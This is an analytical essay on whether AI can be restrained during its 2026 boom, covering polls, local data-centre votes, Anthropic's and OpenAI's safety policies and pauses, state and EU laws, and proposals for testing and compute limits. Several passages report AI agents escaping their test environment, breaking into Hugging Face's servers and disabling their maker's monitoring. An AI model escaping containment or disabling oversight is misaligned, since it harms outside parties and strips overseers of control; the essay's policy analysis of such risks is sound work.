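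A single standard can be too strict for some diseases and too loose for others. Drug regulators usually want less than a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what the figure should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving bad drugs equally with the harm of rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the figure was 24–28%, because patients have little to lose from a drug that fails. For prostate cancer, which is usually much slower, it was 1.2–1.5%, stricter than the usual standard.

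In 1992, Congress tried to speed up drug approval without lowering the standard of proof by letting the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines and hired more reviewers. Typical review times roughly halved. But the fees now pay for most of the agency's work on new drugs, and the agency must renegotiate them with the industry every five years.

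## Whether AI fits the pattern

AI allows a test that the earlier cases do not, because its boom is still under way and nobody can choose evidence to fit a known outcome. If visible benefits distract people from a technology's risks, worry about AI should have faded as its use spread. But if those who profit block restraint, the public may worry a great deal and still get few limits.

### The benefits so far

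OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The share of US adults who had never used an AI tool fell from 33% to 27% in about a year, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026).

It is harder to say how much more these people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered output doubled with AI. The programmers proposed twice as many code changes, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. One likely reason releases rose less than coding is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes a third of the time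 needed to release a program, a tool that makes it instantaneous allows at most 50% more releases.

The effect on the whole economy is also smaller than it first looks. In the third quarter of 2026, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). But GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $90 million on foreign chips, GDP rises by only $10 million. The economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added (Econbrowser,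 *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026).

The most obvious gains have gone to shareholders. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, reports that 41 AI-related companies made up almost 49% of the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index, in October 2026. That was a larger share than in any earlier boom he compares except the railways, though his 41 companies include some electricity companies. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices. A rule that lowered AI companies' share prices could therefore hurt shops and restaurants that have nothing to do with AI, which is the kind of automatic punishment Lindblom described.

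Ordinary savers also have a stake, through their pensions. A Bloomberg analysis, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), found that more than 70 pension funds had about 44% of their share investments in technology companies. Few people had investments on that scale in asbestos or leaded petrol.

Officials at the International Monetary Fund are already worried about these share prices. One concern, described in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), is circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales rise, and investors take this as a sign of strong demand. The Fund reviewed 14 deals of this general kind and found about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for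 $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. This resembles Minsky's account of a boom, in which new borrowing creates the profits that make earlier borrowing look safe.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank puts the debts and other commitments of the largest data-centre owners at more than $4 trillion. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that officials at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve pointed to the risk of an AI bubble in the same month.

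Officials, at least, are paying attention to the risk of a crash in AI shares. Central bankers are giving the warnings themselves in 2026, whereas most of those at Jackson Hole in 2005 dismissed Rajan's warning. Officials are mostly concerned about losses to investors and banks, although the Bank of England also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

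### Whether people have stopped worrying

Americans worried less about AI for a while as its use spread. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought it did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Pew Research Center, which asks a different question, found no such dip overall but did find a marked change by age (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

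| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Concern about AI has risen fastest among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots. If people overlooked a technology's harms simply because they were enjoying its benefits, we would expect the opposite. Many of these adults expect AI to leave them worse off, since 73% think it will reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. They may like using chatbots but fear how employers will use AI.

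Individual users look more like the students in the affect heuristic experiments. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who rarely or never used it. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, or frightened people may avoid it. But liking AI does not seem to stop people from wanting limits on it, since 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only slightly below the 66% of all adults.

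People also say they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey with the same title as the March one, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported a poll in which 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the Quinnipiac figures are better evidence.

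The worry is widespread but may not be deep. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet in Navigator Research's October survey, only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, while 61% chose inflation and living costs. That 21% was three times the figure in December 2025, but it is still low if most people think their survival is at stake. A weaker version of the inattention view is therefore still plausible, in which people acknowledge a danger when a pollster mentions it but seldom think about it otherwise.

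Politicians have little to gain from public worry about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans hold that view, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly. A voter who wants limits on AI has no clear party to vote for, and would probably vote based on living costs anyway.

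These surveys rule out the possibility that Americans are too pleased with AI to notice its dangers. The results are consistent with something blocking restraint, but they cannot show whether the obstacle is the industry or the public's other priorities. The surveys cover only the United States.

### The limits voters and schools have chosen

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters chose these limits during a boom, without waiting for a slump, a substitute or a disaster at a data centre, which counts against the claim that societies rarely restrain a technology while its benefits are visibly accumulating.

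Voters who opposed data centers had mostly local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility costs and pollution.

Olson's theory explains this well, because here the victims are the concentrated group. Suppose a data centre adds $200 a year to the bills of 5,000 households, or $1 million in total, and is worth 5 cents a year to each of 100 million users, or $5 million in total. The households will notice and turn up to vote, and the users will not. The company is well organised too, but lobbying legislators is less useful when residents decide the question themselves. But the near-total defeat does not show how most towns would vote, because campaigners tend to put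 a question on the ballot where they expect to win.

These votes do little directly about the largest risks, because training a model in a different county does not make it safer. But if enough places refuse data centres, opposition to noise and high bills could slow the growth of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, by making it harder to house the chips. Catalytic converters similarly forced lead out of petrol, though they were meant for other pollutants. According to 凤凰网's account of the Bloomberg analysis, American shares fell after the election because investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow construction. The Bank of England also lists uncertainty about the pace of data-centre building among the causes of recent swings in share prices.

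In Texas, opposition to data centres has reached state politics. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. The senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax exemption that may cost $3.3 billion.

Schools have restricted AI for an equally visible reason, its effect on pupils' work. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These are real limits on a popular technology, but they cost AI companies little and do not restrict the development of new models.

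So Americans can restrain AI while it is booming, at least where the harm is local and the people harmed can vote on it. That may not extend to the small chance of losing control of a powerful system, because that risk isn't concentrated in any one place.

### The argument from the prize

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the rewards of AI are the main obstacle to restraining it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that AI is so powerful and lucrative that human civilisation will find it very hard to restrain it at all. He expects that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

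Amodei also describes a change of mood that is consistent with the claim about visible benefits. He thinks fear of AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that since then "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions", even though he believes the danger is closer. He blames the shift partly on the people who warned most loudly, because they provoked a backlash by demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He wants companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass limited rules, and would support much stronger action only with better evidence of imminent danger.

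The belief that nobody can stop AI is convenient for the head of an AI company, because it makes his decision to keep building look harmless. He also stands to gain financially. According to 凤凰网, investors have suggested that Anthropic could be worth $1.4–1.5 trillion when it goes public. His interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the argument against other evidence.

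The surveys only partly fit the pattern. Most Americans do not seem greatly impressed by AI's benefits, and say they would give some of them up. Restraint is hardest for the people who build AI, invest in it or compete with other countries over it.

Most limits also take away only part of a technology's rewards, while the argument assumes that restraint means giving up all of them. American drug companies, for example, have prospered under the 1962 approval law. A rule that delayed a new AI model by six months for testing would cost its maker a great deal but leave most of the reward.

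Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned the idea of an unavoidable race in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. If the technology is likely to kill whoever builds it, no one gains by building it first, so the case for racing depends on how large people think the danger is. This is a good reply to anyone who expects catastrophe and still insists on racing, but it will not persuade a government that thinks the danger is small.

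Korzekwa notes that it was often unclear who could collect the gains from earlier technologies. This supports Amodei more than his critics, because AI companies can charge for what they make, so their incentive to develop AI is much closer to its full value.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI needs no unusual restraint because it is an ordinary technology that will spread slowly. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

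The main argument in "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from its use. Researchers may improve a model in months, but a company then has to build a product around it, and customers have to change how they work. Electric power took about forty years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they gained much from it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. An American company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

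Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a more intelligent system automatically becomes more powerful. Power depends on what people allow the system to do, and they can restrict its access, monitor it and shut it off. A firm that lets an unreliable agent run its accounts will lose money, so firms have a reason to demand proof of reliability first. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out the fraud.

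They therefore oppose drastic measures based on guesses about extinction. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make matters worse, since one failure or abuse would then affect everybody. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience, which includes stronger defences against attacks and better reporting of accidents.

The gap between coding activity and software releases supports them, since they predicted that sort of gap. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming doesn't refute them, because they expected capabilities to advance faster than use. But some uses face few of the usual obstacles. A criminal who uses AI to attack a bank doesn't have to go through an approval process, as a hospital would. AI companies can also adopt their own models at once. Amodei says that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic and is speeding up work on the next generation of models, so the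 obstacles may be weakest where a loss of control would matter most. Companies might also give agents too much access because their rivals do, just as banks lent too freely in booms.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, it could fit the pattern. Leaded petrol and asbestos were normal technologies. They spread over decades and people remained in control of them, yet serious limits still came very late. If AI is similar, a sudden catastrophe is less likely, but that does not protect against latent harm, such as damage to children's learning that shows only when they are adults. The normal-technology view best supports letting regulators learn from AI's use, which works only if they act on what they learn.

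### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The makers of leaded petrol told the public it was safe, whereas some leaders of AI companies warn that their own product could be catastrophic. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This should make restraint easier, because critics don't have to spend forty years establishing that there may be a danger. But a warning is easy to give. It can advertise how powerful the product is, and the public may take it less seriously when the people giving it keep building. It would be much more convincing if the companies supported a rule that reduced their own sales.

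AI is also moving much faster than the earlier cases, which mostly makes restraint harder. The American government took about half a century to start phasing out leaded petrol, and by then nearly everyone depended on it. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a legislature may pass rules for systems that are already out of date. Dangers can arrive quickly too. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70% of cases where attackers exploited a software flaw in 2026, the maker had almost no time to fix it first, more than double the share in 2021. But speed helps those who want limits in one way, because chips become outdated within a few years. If construction slowed, owners would soon have less sunk investment to defend than the owners of a power station built to last forty years.

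Competition between states makes restraint harder. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If he is right, the two countries are in the same position as the two banks that kept up risky lending. Each does better by carrying on, even if both would gain from stopping together. An agreement would help only if each could check on the other. The Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem with trade restrictions, but counting tonnes of CFCs is easier than knowing what another country is doing with its computers. Public opinion is less of an obstacle than Trump's position suggests, since fewer than half of Americans in the Associated Press poll thought competing with China on AI was highly important.

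AI in general has no obvious substitute, whereas other chemicals could replace CFCs, so a ban on all AI is very unlikely. A limit on frontier AI is different, because people could keep using existing models in place of new ones. They would lose only improvements they have never seen, much as Europeans lost little they could see by not growing genetically modified crops. Investors would lose more, since they bought shares expecting those improvements. Such a limit should therefore be easier to defend to users than to shareholders.

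Finally, AI may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whereas a gram of lead was as poisonous in 1970 as in 1925. A record without serious harm would then be a poor guide to the next model's safety, even for people who weigh the evidence correctly. Amodei adds that problems may arise in training without appearing in tests or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances. These risks strengthen the case for early limits, but they also make limits harder to win, since each uneventful year gives opponents a better record to cite. Rules usually follow a disaster, but weaker AI systems may cause smaller accidents first, and these could prompt limits before a catastrophe.

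## Which limits on AI exist and how they have held

AI has already had small accidents of the kind that could prompt early limits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within four months, OpenAI had twice paused its most advanced work and California had sued the company. But most current limits are older than the break-in, and AI companies wrote the first ones for themselves.

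### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on when its models would become too dangerous to develop further without better safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under its own policy, Anthropic would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a set threshold, the company had to add stricter protection against misuse and theft. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to stop developing and releasing models until it could. Like the rules that have lasted best in other industries, these requirements would take effect without anyone declaring an emergency. But Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy.

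The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build filters against dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that the stricter safeguards introduced in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost. But the promise to pause was always conditional. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

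On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its main reason was that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two banks that kept up risky lending had the same problem, since each would lose by stopping alone.

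Anthropic also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic would later need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. It said the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

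Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to say it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Any threshold that a company applies to itself has this defect, but letting somebody else decide whether the threshold had been crossed would also have fixed it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the company's existing safeguards but weakened some of its promises about future ones. A promise to protect its models from theft by foreign states became a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The new policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and commits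 Anthropic at that point only to pursuing goals in a non-binding roadmap. To compensate, the new policy introduced public reports every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, since they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise it would not keep. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk while defending the model's release will attract much less attention. Anthropic removed its most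 demanding promise during a boom, before that promise had ever forced it to stop.

### What outside reviewers found

Readers of the risk reports must largely trust Anthropic, which assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out. Its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, but the company did let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine part of its first report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

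According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it noted that the evidence could still support the old rating.

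METR can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but it can't delay a release, and Anthropic has no duty to answer it. American air-crash investigators can't order changes either, but the aviation regulator must answer their recommendations.

### Pauses after accidents

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to release very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. That promise could not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not released them.

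After the break-in, OpenAI went beyond its written promise by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, August 2026). On 25 September it announced another pause because an agent had again escaped from its test environment. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the training run in which the escape had occurred, but kept ChatGPT running, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). The newspaper also reports that Anthropic, after accidents of its own, moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

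These limits were voluntary and came in the middle of a boom. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but outsiders can't easily check how much the company gave up. Two weeks before announcing the pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company with that shortage can use the chips freed by a pause to serve paying customers, so OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to.

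OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and it had another new internal model by November. The makers of leaded petrol likewise controlled how long their 1925 halt would last. All these AI pauses followed accidents, as expected from the claim about timing, but the accidents were far smaller than the disasters that led to drug approval or tanker insurance.

### What the law requires

California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They don't need permission to release a model, and they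 may change their framework if they publish their reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei described the New York and California laws and Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as transparency legislation. The three laws make companies disclose more about the dangers but mostly let the companies decide how to respond.

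The calculation threshold, which legislators chose to single out the most powerful models, may also be too high to cover some of the best ones in the world. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run, and many used far fewer. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models may still qualify, because California also counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning.

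The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of general-purpose models above it must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies and require them to withdraw a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission can also update the threshold without a new law.

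Other parts of the AI Act have held less well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It cited delays in writing the technical standards and wanted to make compliance easier for business. Still, the EU adopted serious rules for frontier AI during a boom, without waiting for a disaster. That was probably easier because most of the leading developers were American or Chinese, just as few European farmers had been growing genetically modified crops.

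American federal policy on AI has changed with each president, since a president can quickly issue executive orders and revoke a predecessor's. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei welcomed a later order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

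### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He accuses the company of misleading the public and calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

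A public nuisance claim can do more than ordinary liability, because a court can order a company to stop endangering people before the worst harm occurs. This is especially useful for an unlikely disaster that could cause far more damage than the company could pay for. But the state has to prove its case, and such cases can be slow. Californian cities and counties began suing lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019, a period in which an AI company might release dozens of models.

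The suit may also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable its monitoring. If companies expect their safety findings to become evidence against them, they have a reason to publish less or investigate less closely. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, which would remove the advantage of staying silent.

### How the limits compare

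| Limit | Trigger | Who decides | Who must make the case | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Dangerous abilities in tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, to itself | Promise to pause dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's release rule | Dangerous abilities in tests | OpenAI | OpenAI, to itself | In place, but did not cover the July accident |
| OpenAI's pauses | An accident | OpenAI | OpenAI, to itself | Kept, but short |
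| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations | The company writes its framework; a court can fine it | The state | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ calculations | As in California | The state | Weakened; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developing frontier AI | The company, which must disclose its methods | The state | Passed in 2026 |
| EU rules for frontier AI | 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Partly the maker | In force |
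| EU rules for high-risk uses | Use in a listed field | National authorities | Mostly the maker | Commission proposed a delay |
| US reporting order of 2023 | 10²⁶ calculations | The president | The maker, by reporting its tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's suit | Alleged danger and deception | A court | The state | Undecided |

None of these limits requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, as a drug company must. The European rules come closest, because they oblige the maker to deal with the risk and let an outside authority intervene. The promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice did not last. The laws have mostly survived so far, but they have been in force for less than two years and require fairly little.

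### Amodei's plan to test AI like aircraft

Amodei wants much stronger rules than his company, Anthropic, has supported in the past. He favoured transparency first because, he says, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how AI's dangers would appear, and a detailed law might have missed the real ones. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules, partly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed a serious threat to computer security.

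Under his plan, companies would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a threshold of computing power. The testers could be officials or private firms that the government authorised and inspected. They would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

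The plan could stop Anthropic from selling its best model, which makes the company's warnings more convincing. It would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which removes the company's main reason for not pausing alone. But it might favour large companies over small ones. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, warns that high compliance costs can protect established companies, and says startups doubt that exemptions based on revenue spare them.

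A fixed threshold of computing power becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose testing is required at 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ calculations today will need only 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. An equally dangerous model would then be exempt from testing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power. That could work, but only if the regulator is allowed to act quickly and companies report their figures honestly.

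Testers may also not know enough. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail, but frontier AI has no comparable record of failures, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed its thresholds. So it matters who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Amodei writes that the government should block models that do not meet high safety standards, which seems to put the burden on the maker. But he also writes that it should act if testing shows an unacceptable risk, which seems to put the burden on the government. An inconclusive test would stop a release under the first rule but not the second.

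Private testers would need protection from the companies they test. Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and AI companies that could choose their own testers would have a reason to pick lenient ones. Blocking releases would also not prevent accidents like the July break-in, because a model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested. Aircraft makers, by contrast, can usually keep test flights away from the public.

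An American rule could cover foreign models sold in the United States, much as the Basel buffer covers foreign banks' local lending. The rule could not stop another government from building a dangerous model for its own use. How much the United States would lose by testing depends on how long the tests take and how close its rivals are.

Frazier is more worried about acting too early. He argues that legislators often regulate AI without evidence that their measures work, and he wants laws to expire unless legislators renew them. Expiry dates would help remove bad rules, but they would also force supporters of a good rule to win another vote, perhaps at the height of a boom. A better compromise might be a compulsory review that leaves the rule in force unless the legislature votes to change it.

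### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting its power relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

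One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

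Perplexity does have an advantage over computing power as a measure, because it improves when a company finds a more efficient way to train models, even if the company uses no extra chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but he thinks perplexity would make a poor limit by itself because it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. In his figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, two OpenAI models have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5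 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. A company could therefore stay within the limit and make its models much more capable by expanding the second stage, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

The companies' figures are also not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Code that is easier to predict gives a lower loss, so two equally good models could receive different scores. Companies that marked their own tests would be tempted to choose ones on which they score well, much as Chile's finance ministers would be tempted to choose a convenient copper price if they set the official one. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would help if the companies could not remove them for unwelcome findings.

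Any limit would also have to keep up with the technology. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose negotiators set a limit at a loss 0.05 below the current best. At the old rate, they would have more than two years to agree on safeguards before a company reached it, but at the new rate they would have about four months, which is less time than studies of biological risk can take.

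An agreement between companies would end rivalry only among those that joined. OpenAI says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, so governments may not let their own companies stop. American competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so the companies might need official approval.

Governments could instead limit the supply of computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips from the factory to their users, building limits into the hardware, and inspecting data centres. Inspectors could count chips more easily than measure a model's abilities, which might make a treaty between rival states possible. But the proposal's supporters admit that the political will it requires may not exist, and it would become less effective as companies learned to build powerful models with fewer chips.

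### Preparing to regulate later

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing heavy rules. They explain that nobody knows which dangers will prove most serious, but that governments need years to hire experts and build institutions. They recommend requiring companies to share information, protecting employees who report dangers, writing legal definitions that officials can update, and developing the ability to test models before release. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

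This plan does the most to inform regulators. It gives companies little reason to move abroad, because it requires little of them, and if the danger turns out to be small, society loses only what it spent on preparing. Companies could still mislead regulators by withholding results, so whistleblowers need protection. The plan also has support within the industry. OpenAI has said that policymakers are running out of time to establish durable safeguards.

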